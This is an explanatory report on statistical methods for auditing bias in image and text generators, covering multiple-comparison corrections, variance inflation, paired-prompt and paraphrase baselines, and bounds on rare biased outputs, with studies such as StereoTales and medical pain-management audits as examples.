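Rahman and colleagues built a small predictive model, or surrogate, to reduce the computation needed to test many guidance scales. Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns noise into a picture in 50 steps. The researchers decoded the unfinished picture at each step and used CLIP to score how masculine it looked. They then trained the surrogate, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), to predict how the score would change at the next step from up to 25 earlier scores and the guidance scale. The surrogate starts from the score of the initial noise and predicts one step at a time until it reaches a final score.

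The researchers tested the surrogate on prompts for a lawyer, a friendly librarian and a lead scientist. For each prompt, they generated pictures from 1,000 seeds at each of six guidance scales between 0 and 9, and kept 200 seeds for testing. They then compared the surrogate's scores with those of pictures actually generated from these 200 seeds at eight new scales, four of which were higher than any used in training.

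The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. It ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. All eight results for the lawyer prompt were within the range that resampling the real scores would produce, but three of the eight for the librarian and three for the scientist were not. The largest distance, for the scientist at a guidance scale of 20, means that the average score could be off by up to 9.3 points, nearly as much as the audit's tolerance of 10 points.

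For the final audit, Rahman and colleagues drew 1,000 surrogate samples per setting and used 90% intervals:

| Prompt | Gap, standard generator | Gap, with StayFair | Verdict for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer | 37–47 points | 16–26 points | Violated |
| Librarian | 41–51 points | 34–44 points | Violated |
| Scientist | 7–17 points | 4–14 points | Inconclusive |

These intervals cover the randomness of the surrogate's samples but not errors in its predictions, which drawing more samples would not correct. The violations are probably real, because most of the gaps are far beyond the tolerance. The closest case is the lawyer prompt with StayFair, where the lower end of the interval is about 6 points over the limit. The surrogate's distance for the lawyer prompt was at most 0.056 with the standard generator. Graphs of the average scores show similar patterns for the surrogate and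 the real pictures, but Rahman and colleagues don't report how often the two methods lead to the same verdict. The scientist prompt would be the most useful test, since a small error there could change the result.

The surrogate takes 0.26 seconds per sample, which is 19.4 times faster than the 5.04 seconds needed to generate and score a real picture. But it needed 6,000 fully generated pictures per prompt for training and held-out data, and the researchers made another 1,600 per prompt to check it at the new scales. At the reported speeds, those 7,600 pictures and 8,000 surrogate samples take about 11.2 hours, the same as generating and scoring 8,000 real pictures. That doesn't include the time to train the surrogate or score the unfinished pictures. The method therefore saves time only if auditors want many more samples or scales for the same prompt. It also needs the unfinished pictures,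 so outside auditors could use it on a commercial generator only if the company supplied them.

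## Testing many groups and prompts at once

The worked audit covers 100 occupations, so the auditors make 100 of these comparisons. With that many, some fair prompts will fail their tests by chance, and summary figures such as the largest gap will be too high even if every prompt is fair.

### False alarms

Suppose the true share of men is 50% for all 100 prompts. If the auditors test each one at the 5% level, about five will look biased, and the chance that none will is 0.6%. If the auditors also label the images for race and age, they have 300 tests and can expect about 15 false alarms.

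The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a prompt counts as biased only if its p-value is at most 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit to 5% or less, however the tests are related, but it makes bias much harder to find. With 100 images per occupation, at least 68 people must have the same gender for the prompt to count as biased, compared with 61 without the correction. If the true share of men is 60%, the chance of detecting the skew falls from 46% to about 6%. To raise that chance to 80%, the auditors need about 463 images per occupation, compared with 194 without the correction.

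The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged prompts that are fair. The auditors sort the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with a limit of 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015 and so on. They find the last p-value at or below its limit, then flag that prompt and every prompt with a smaller p-value. If the 30th prompt is the last one flagged, its limit is 0.015. At that limit, 100 fair prompts would produce 1.5 false alarms on average, which is 5% of 30.

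The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent. This assumption suits the worked audit, where each prompt has its own images, but tests of gender, race and age on the same images may be related. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works however the tests are related. With 100 tests, it divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19. This makes the first five limits stricter than Bonferroni's and the later ones more lenient.

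The table shows roughly what to expect from 194 images per occupation if 50 occupations are fair and the other 50 have a true share of 60% men:

| Correction | Biased occupations found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 2.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 33 | 0.8 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 18 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni | 12 | 0.03 |

A developer choosing which occupations to investigate would probably prefer Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni is better for a regulator who plans to name individual occupations publicly, because each false alarm matters. In either case, the auditors have to count every test they ran, including those they don't report.

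### Inflated gaps

The largest gap can mislead even auditors who run no statistical tests. Among 100 prompts that each have a true rate of 50%, the prompt furthest from 50% will typically be about 14 points away if each has 100 images. With 10 images each, it will usually be 40 points away. Auditors can check a striking result by generating new images for that prompt, because those images played no part in selecting it.

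Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this inflation in models that make predictions, where the gaps are differences in accuracy between groups of people. They tested six summary measures, including the difference between the best and worst group and the average distance from the mean. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. The overstatement grew as they split 5,000 people evenly into more groups, because each group became smaller.

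Spreading a fixed number of images over more prompts also makes the prompts look more different from one another, although it is a good way to estimate an overall average. With 10,000 images from a perfectly fair generator, the standard deviation of the prompts' shares would be about 5 points for 100 prompts and 16 points for 1,000.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the amount of inflation is easy to work out. Let Yₖ be the observed share for prompt k, μₖ its true share, and σₖ² the sampling variance of Yₖ. There are K prompts, and a bar over a letter means the average over all of them. The observed variance between prompts is:

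observed variance = ( ΣYₖ² − KȲ² ) / (K − 1)

The expected value of a squared quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. On average, then:

Yₖ² = μₖ² + σₖ²

Ȳ² = μ̄² + Σσₖ² / K²

Putting these into the first formula gives:

expected observed variance = [ Σμₖ² − Kμ̄² + Σσₖ² − Σσₖ²/K ] / (K − 1)

The first two terms, divided by K − 1, are the true variance between prompts. The last two come to Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K, so dividing them by K − 1 leaves the average sampling variance:

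expected observed variance = true variance + Σσₖ² / K

The auditors can therefore estimate each σₖ² from the data and subtract the average. Lum and colleagues use Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/n, where n is the number of images for the prompt. With only about ten images, dividing by n makes the estimated sampling variance about 10% too small, so dividing by n − 1 is better. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual practice is to report zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular for comparing the results of different studies.

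Suppose the true shares in the worked audit average 50% and have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 10 images per prompt, the observed variance would be about 0.034, with 0.010 from the true shares and 0.024 from sampling. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 18 points. Subtracting 0.024 from the observed variance brings the standard deviation back to 10 points. The same subtraction works for the average squared distance from a reference, which is usually what auditors want to know.

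The corrected estimate also needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap gives a bad one unless the auditors correct a second time. The bootstrap resamples the observed images, so each resampled share varies around the observed share, which already varies around the true one. For a prompt with n images, the total sampling variance is:

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is nearly twice the original amount, so subtracting it once leaves about half the inflation. Lum and colleagues tested 95% intervals with no correction, one correction and two corrections on 100 simulated groups of people. When all the groups were equal, the true variance was zero. The twice-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time, and the other two kinds never did. When the groups differed, the twice-corrected intervals contained the true variance 93–95% of the time, compared with 60–68% for one correction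 and 10–15% for none.

The second correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in US census data earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals showed that its success at identifying high earners differed by race and by age. After both corrections, the intervals for race and age included zero. Some groups were tiny (one age group made up 0.1% of the test data), so the model might still treat the groups differently.

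### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for stereotypes by testing a very large number of associations. The researchers asked 23 language models for stories of about 200 words. Each prompt combined one of 79 facts about the main character, such as being Jewish or an immigrant, with one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to jail. The facts covered 19 attributes. Native speakers translated everything by hand, for a total of ten languages. Each model wrote one story for each of the 2,844 combinations in each language, or about 650,000 stories in all.

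The models had to fill in the rest of the character's life. Three language models, two of them among the 23 that wrote the stories, then labeled all 19 attributes of each character by majority vote, using "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence. In a hand check of 30 English and French stories, these labels contradicted the human ones 4.8% of the time on average, but 13.3% of the time for the character's professional field.

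The researchers tested for associations at two levels, separately for each model:

1. Does one attribute depend on another at all? For example, they counted how often characters of each religion worked in each professional field and applied Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least as uneven, given the same totals. They used Benjamini–Hochberg across all the tests that shared a starting attribute, such as religion, and dropped weak relationships.
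2. Which pairs of values are responsible? For each cell of the remaining tables, such as Jewish characters in business, finance or law, a one-sided Fisher test checked whether the count was higher than expected. They used Benjamini–Yekutieli here, because the cells of a table are related.

They also required a lift of at least 2:

lift = share of the group's characters with the attribute / share of all characters in the table with the attribute

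They ran this procedure once with all languages pooled and once for each language, and found 1,580 different associations. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. About eight people rated each association. They counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

Each model produced about 200 benign associations and between 20 and 45 harmful ones. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries. In 12 models, characters in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

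One of those 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 99.7% on the social bias benchmark BBQ, according to an Anthropic figure that Le Jeune and colleagues cite. BBQ scores a model's answers to set questions, while StereoTales tests for patterns across hundreds of stories in which the model chooses the details. The comparison is good evidence that a model can score almost perfectly on BBQ and still produce stereotypes in open-ended writing, such as a disproportionate number of Jewish financiers.

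It is harder to say how serious 20 to 45 harmful associations are. There is no comparison with human writers, and the prompt encouraged the models to reveal details such as the character's age, religion and income, which most requests for a story don't. The list of harmful associations is also mixed. Raters considered it more harmful to make city dwellers childless than to make financiers Jewish. Only about eight people rated each of the 1,580 associations, so some associations will have received a high median harm rating by chance, which is another multiple-comparisons problem.

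Some of the associations could be false alarms too. The corrections applied within each model, language and starting attribute, but the final list combines results from all of them. Of the 50 associations that people rated most harmful, 14 came from only one model, which makes them much less convincing than an association that turns up in all 23.

### What 36 stories can detect

Each of the 79 facts has only 36 stories per model and language, so the analysis of a single language can find only strong associations. Suppose one model gives finance jobs to 25% of Jewish characters and 10% of characters of each of the other five religions. The average across the six religions is 12.5%, so the lift is 2. In one language, this would typically mean 9 of 36 Jewish characters and 18 of the 180 others, for a p-value of about 0.018. That is far above the Benjamini–Yekutieli limit of about 0.00016 for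 the strongest association in the table, which has 66 cells (six religions and 11 professional fields).

To get below that limit, at least 14 of the 36 Jewish characters would have to work in finance. If the true share is 25%, this happens only about 5% of the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a true share of about 45%. The limit is somewhat looser if the same table contains other strong associations.

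Pooling the ten languages gives 360 stories for each fact, which is more than enough to detect this association if it is equally strong in every language. If it exists in only one language, the pooled share of Jewish characters in finance would be 11.5%, a lift of only about 1.1.

The lift threshold excludes some large differences, no matter how many stories there are. For example, immigration status has only two values, citizen and immigrant. If 60% of immigrants and 20% of citizens in the stories had low incomes, the average would be 40% and the lift for immigrants only 1.5, so the audit would not flag this threefold difference. A lift of 2 is also impossible for any attribute that more than half of all characters have.

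Low power also complicates the finding that stereotypes depend on the language. In an analysis that dropped the lift threshold, Le Jeune and colleagues report that about half of the harmful associations produced by a model appeared in at most two of the ten languages. But if an association were equally strong in all ten languages and each test had a 20% chance of detecting it, it would be detected in two languages on average.

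Two other results are better evidence that the language matters. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, and this cluster reappeared in 81% of the bootstrap samples. Chance misses wouldn't tend to group neighbouring countries together. The researchers also listed in advance which groups were minorities where each language is spoken. In most of the statistically significant results, these groups had more harmful associations in the language spoken where they are a minority than in other languages. The British raters may have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, so the counts for languages other than English are probably too low.

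An experiment with prompt wording shows how correcting for multiple comparisons can change a result. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations found in at least two models from 393 to 327, which was clearly significant. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, with a p-value of 0.039. The researchers had compared three versions of the prompt in pairs, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the p-value by three. This raised it to 0.118, which was no longer significant. Asking the models to focus on fairness and objectivity made no measurable difference.

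### Pink cars and rose gold laptops

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* is a similar audit of images, but of objects instead of people. The researchers asked five image generators for eight kinds of objects, first without naming a group ("car") and then for each of nine groups ("car for women"), with 20 images per prompt. This gave 360 combinations of generator, object and group to compare with the neutral prompts. A vision-language model labelled features such as colour and proposed some of the features itself.

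For each feature, the researchers compared the two sets of images with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the sets have the same mix of values and 1 if they have no values in common. The average over all the features was highest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295), and lowest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234). The researchers conclude that a supposedly neutral object looks most like one for a middle-aged or white person.

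These scores are inflated in the same way as the gaps between prompts. Even two sets of 20 images from the same prompt would have a divergence of about 0.07 for a feature with five equally common values. A permutation test takes this into account. To compare the 20 neutral cars with the 20 cars for women, it would mix all 40 images, divide them at random into two sets of 20, and recalculate the score. Repeating this many times shows how large a score chance alone produces. The p-value is the proportion of random divisions that score at least as high as the original division by prompt.

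The researchers found that 74.7% of the 360 combinations, or about 269, were significant at the 1% level. If naming a group never made a difference, about four would be significant by chance. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a 5% false discovery rate would keep all 269, so false alarms can't explain the overall result. But the tests are not independent, because all nine groups are compared with the same 20 neutral images. For example, an unusual set of neutral car images could affect nine results at once.

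The tests show that naming a group changes the object. This is not always bias, because some users may want a different design. The lack of variety within groups is more worrying. In 26.6% of all combinations of prompt and feature, all 20 images had the same value. For example, one generator made all 20 laptops for women rose gold. It may still make some in other colors. If 90% of its laptops for women were rose gold, all 20 in a sample would be rose gold about 12% of the time.

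Reducing the gap between groups doesn't necessarily restore variety within them. In a smaller test with cars and sofas, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by about 31% on average. Within groups, the output became more varied for one of the three generators and more uniform for the other two, although these changes were not statistically significant overall.

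### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Auditors can calculate confidence bounds that have at least a 95% chance of all being correct, instead of testing each group. With the Bonferroni correction, the worked audit's margin for each occupation grows from about 10 points to 17. An auditor can then pick out any occupation after seeing the results, and the 95% guarantee still applies.

Bonferroni is wasteful when groups overlap. The worked audit could also report on medical jobs, jobs that require a degree and jobs with a uniform. These groups share many of the same images, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take this into account. Their method was designed for predictive models, but the idea carries over to shares of images:

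1. Draw a new sample, with replacement, from the audit data.
2. Calculate how far each group's result has moved from its original value, relative to its usual sampling error.
3. Record the largest of these movements across all the groups.
4. Repeat many times and find the value that the largest movement stays below in 95% of the samples.
5. Use this value to set the margin for every group.

If the groups overlap a lot, the largest movement tends to be smaller than for the same number of separate groups, so the margins are narrower. For 100 separate occupations, the margins are almost no narrower than Bonferroni's. Sampling errors are hard to estimate for very small groups, so the method uses a more cautious margin for groups below a chosen size.

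Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying that a model is adequate for a group from flagging a group as badly treated. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they require all certificates to be correct at once but only limit the false discovery rate for flags. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

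Tang and colleagues (October 2026) combine the stricter of their tolerance tests, described earlier, with Benjamini–Hochberg. They prove that in large samples this controls the false discovery rate if the groups don't overlap and the reference is known exactly. The worked audit meets both conditions, since each occupation has its own images and the reference is 50%. Its auditors could use this method to list occupations that exceed the 5-point tolerance while limiting the expected share of false entries.

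The screening tests are more sensitive but lack this protection. Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 observations each. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test flagged at least one group in 5% of the audits, while the two screening tests did so in 27% and 90%. In another simulation, half of the groups exceeded the tolerance. The more sensitive screening test found 58% of these groups and the strict test found 19%. On average, 16% of that screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the strict test's.

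Tang and colleagues also analysed COMPAS, comparing how often Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Their 90% lower bound for the difference was 2.51 percentage points, which they present as stronger than the 1.87 points from Cherian and Candès's method. But their formula treats the rate for white defendants as known exactly, although they estimated it from the same data. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap recalculates that rate in every sample, so some of the apparent gain may come from ignoring its uncertainty.

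To claim that all 100 occupations are within the tolerance, the auditors need an equivalence test for each one, because an occupation can be outside the tolerance without being flagged. They don't need to correct for multiple tests if the generator passes only when every occupation does. If any occupation is outside the tolerance, that occupation has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the generator has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit.

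A fair generator will often fail an audit that tests many occupations. With 857 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced generator has an 80% chance of passing each test at a 5-point tolerance, but almost no chance of passing all 100. Raising its chance of passing the whole audit to 80% would take about 2,200 images per occupation, or 220,000 in total.

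## Paired prompts that differ in one detail

As with images, auditors can test a text generator for bias by changing only the word in a prompt that indicates a person's group, such as a name, pronoun or nationality. For example, they might describe the same patient once as "he" and once as "she" and ask how to treat the patient's pain. If the generator treats the two groups alike, its answers should be the same on average.

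### Why auditors use pairs

Pairing removes the variation between prompts, which is often much larger than the bias. Suppose that a language model rates patients' pain from 0 to 10. Its ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points between cases, because some injuries hurt more than others, and 0.5 points between repeated answers to the same case. If auditors use 50 cases about men and 50 different cases about women, the standard error of the difference in average ratings is:

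√( 2 × (2² + 0.5²) / 50 ) = 0.41

If they instead use 50 cases and present each one once with a man and once with a woman, the severity of the case cancels out:

√( 2 × 0.5² / 50 ) = 0.10

An unpaired comparison would need 850 cases per group for the same precision. The calculation assumes that changing the gender has the same effect in every case. If the effect varies, the paired standard error is larger.

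Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared each patient with a white man on the same case and random seed. They tested 24 configurations of 17 language models on six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases for studying bias in pain treatment. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after a correction for false discoveries. For pain ratings, equivalence tests put 237 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons within a quarter of a point, which is strong evidence of equal treatment. The evidence on opioids is weaker because their first study, of four models and six cases, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity, as the white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses depending on the model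 and settings.

Young and Matthews stated race and sex outright in some prompts and used only a name in others, with two names per group in case one had an unusual effect. Changing a name can change more than the group it signals, because names also differ in how common and familiar they are and in how a model splits them into pieces, as *CineSubBench* (2026) points out. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), adding the surname Smith to a request for a story about a doctor changed the doctors from 73% women to 99% men. An auditor who used "Smith" to signal ethnicity would also have changed the doctors' gender.

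As a check, auditors can swap names within a group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" as well as changing patients' genders. Auditors can also signal the group in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect and explicit labels. The result from a single type of cue differed from the majority result on which group did better in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender.

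### Any edit changes some answers

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that even a plain change from "he" to "she" alters the text as well as the patient's gender. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of one model's answers, but this is weak evidence of bias because paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27).

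That result comes from the smaller of two models, which has 8 billion parameters. The larger one, with 70 billion, changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that gender mattered, but the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, much smaller than the full 7.4%.

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) found similar sensitivity to wording in *Testing for LLM response differences*. When they asked a model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, a trivial rewording raised the share of "yes" answers from 87% to 95%.

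### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to compare the effect of the group term with the effect of a harmless edit of the same size:

1. Swap the group terms and measure what share of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) this changes.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens but keeping the meaning. In one 58-token question, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase only changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".
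3. For each prompt, measure how far each edit moved the model's output, and subtract one from the other.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess is greater than zero.
5. If there is reason to expect bias in one direction, estimate it with a regression.

The edits need to be the same size because larger ones change more answers. For one triage question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%.

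In the third step, the researchers mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer:

excess = divergence(original, swapped) − divergence(original, paraphrased)

The divergence shows how much the probabilities moved, but not which group benefited. The regression adds the direction:

output after swap − output after paraphrase = β × direction + error

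The direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer of interest. A negative β means the answer becomes less likely when the person is a woman.

Yang and colleagues checked that the method could detect an obvious effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model they tested changed 87% of its answers, far more than after a paraphrase. A harder check is to plant an effect as small as the bias in question and see whether the method detects it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a paired audit of names, found no significant result in 36 planned comparisons. Its method reliably recovered large planted effects, but not effects as small as those in dispute.

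### What survived the baseline

The main reanalysis used MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions and edited versions of them. Its creators had reported that changes to gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models with four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. The models answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient needed a clinic visit. Applying five measures of change to each combination of model, edit and question gave 120 tests.

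Only five of the 120 tests were significant after correction, all for colourful language in the smaller model. These five effects may be slightly inflated, because some of the paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the colourful versions did. None of the gender tests was significant, but 100 descriptions are too few to rule out a small effect, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect.

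The reanalysis of Q-Pain is less convincing. The original study had found racial disparities in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Yang and colleagues repeated it and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. In four of the five, paraphrasing the prompt also significantly changed the probability of refusing treatment, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was the cause. But both effects could be real, and a significant effect of paraphrasing doesn't show that it explains the differences between groups.

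Their regression compares the two effects directly. It found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients compared with white ones, relative to the matched paraphrases, in GPT-2 or in two newer models. However, it didn't test differences between Asian men and other non-white groups, which made up three of the five significant gaps in GPT-2.

The same method did find clear gender bias when two Qwen3 models classified 4,472 biographies from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, as describing either a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰ in both models. For a biography that a model had given even odds, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The models' predictions were usually much further from even odds, so in the larger model the share of answers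 that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase.

### Why counts of changed answers miss bias

If a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the most probable answer, so a count of changed answers misses the shift. Measures that use the probabilities can detect it. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while counts of changed answers detected them little more often than the 5% false alarm rate.

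Counts are also insensitive when auditors sample one answer to each version. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why. If the probability of "yes" is p for one version and q for the other, the expected share of pairs with different answers is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ [ 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q) ] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is how often the model would give different answers if auditors ran the same version twice, averaged over the two versions. The bias adds only the square of the difference between the two versions' rates. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 50% of men and 40% of women with the same symptoms. Then 50% of the pairs will have different answers, compared with an average of 49% when the same version is run twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that finding no more differences between versions than within them isn't evidence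 of fairness.

Auditors can detect this bias with McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. In 500 such pairs, the model would recommend a scan only for the man in about 150 and only for the woman in about 100. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't measure direction either, which matters for another of Yang and colleagues' reanalyses. They used 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people. In the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase, but these tests didn't account for direction. If the paraphrases raised the odds of "yes" in some scenarios and lowered them in others, a consistent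 shift of this size could still be a real disparity. Auditors would have to check whether they did, because paraphrases can also shift answers consistently in one direction, as they did in GPT-2.

### When only the outputs are available

Many commercial services don't reveal a model's probabilities, and auditors can learn little about a long text from the probability of the next token. In these cases, they have to compare repeated outputs from each prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts the outputs to lists of numbers, as Urman and colleagues did with revised prompts, and tests whether the two sets differ.

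Rerunning the original prompt measures the randomness of sampling, but not the effect of changing the text. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that one model changed 5.41% of its verdicts after identity swaps and 1.33% when rerun. This shows that the swaps had an effect, though paraphrases might have changed just as many verdicts. Yang and colleagues compared the MedPerturb edits with reruns and found significant differences in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of those 14 differences were not significant against the paraphrase baseline, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

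Using the same paraphrases for every case creates another problem. A wording that makes "yes" more likely may do so in many cases, so the cases are no longer independent. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) compared two sets of sentences that all expressed a wish to buy sneakers. In some set-ups, standard paired tests indicated a difference more than 80% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

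One solution is a permutation test that averages the difference over all cases for each paraphrase, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages. With five paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so auditors need at least six to reach the 5% level. For nearly every model, 20 paraphrases with five runs each detected real differences more often than five paraphrases with 20 runs each.

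### Whether there is a disparity, and what causes it

A harmful difference between groups is still harmful even if the model is sensitive to other edits. In the scan example, women are worse off even if changing "somewhat" to "fairly" would affect the men as much, because the difference in scans consistently affects women, while a change of wording can affect anyone.

To test for a disparity, auditors should compare the groups' outcomes over many cases, including the direction of the differences. The paraphrase baseline tests whether changing the group term has an effect beyond that of an ordinary edit. Yang and colleagues' null results mostly concern this second question, so they don't show that the groups get equal outcomes. Developers need to know the cause of a disparity because they might otherwise waste effort correcting gender bias in a model whose output changes with any rewording.

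The wording still matters when measuring the disparity. If a company puts every patient's details into one fixed template, auditors should test that template, because its quirks affect every patient. If users write their own prompts, a gap found with one wording might disappear with another, so auditors should average over many. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which studied decisions about complaints, measures systematic differences between 36 personas. It separately measures the chance that two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, lead to different monetary decisions.

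### Paired audits of longer text

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) collected enough outputs to examine individual cases. They took 50 real patient notes, made a male and a female version of each, and asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. They then checked how high the correct diagnosis ranked in each of the 10,000 lists.

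The rankings differed significantly in 11 of the 50 notes, with women worse off in eight and men in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, which ranked 6.2 on average for the man and 9.1 for the woman. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large, but without paraphrases it is unclear whether another small edit would have had a similar effect. The split of eight to three is weak evidence of a general bias against women, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

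*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared summaries of male and female versions of 617 care notes about older people in London. Four models summarised each version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Rickman also tested three tools for scoring the summaries' sentiment and rejected one because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently.

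Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's. Of the 19 times it used the word "disabled", 18 were about men. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Gemma also used significantly more words about physical and mental health for men across the full set, which is good evidence of a disparity. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the same notes, so swapping the gender doesn't inevitably produce them. Gemma might be more sensitive to any edit, which Rickman could test by having it summarise paraphrases of the same notes.

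## Bias that appears rarely

Bias can be rare in two ways. Sometimes a single output is enough to recognise it, as with the racist caricature that appeared in one of every 500 pictures of a bus stop. In other cases, no single output is objectionable, but a small share of prompts gives skewed results, which barely change the average over all prompts. Auditors need different samples and calculations for the two cases.

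### When no bad output turns up

If a fraction p of a generator's outputs are caricatures, the chance that n independent outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This result is called the rule of three. With 10,000 clean outputs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a billion pictures could still include as many as 300,000 caricatures, or none. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean outputs.

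According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial, and the rule also works for subgroups. In the worked audit, for example, 100 clean images of judges give a bound of 3% for that prompt. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels, in which the rule's numerator rises from 3 to 4.6 at 99% confidence.

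The calculation assumes that the auditors would recognise every bad output they saw. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The general formula for the bound is 3/(n × sensitivity), so the bound doubles if a labeller recognises only half of all caricatures.

The outputs must also be independent, but the worked audit's 10,000 images come from only 100 prompts. Some prompts might produce caricatures nearly every time while others never do. In that worst case, the effective sample size is 100, and the bound for the whole prompt population is 3% instead of 0.03%. To get the 0.03% bound without assuming anything about the prompts, auditors have to draw 10,000 prompts and generate one image from each.

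### Skews that disappear in the average

Now suppose that 1% of prompts yield 90% men and the rest yield 50%. The overall share of men is:

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 50% = 50.4%

An audit that checks the overall share with a 5-point tolerance should pass this generator. But if users request a billion pictures, ten million of them will come from the skewed prompts.

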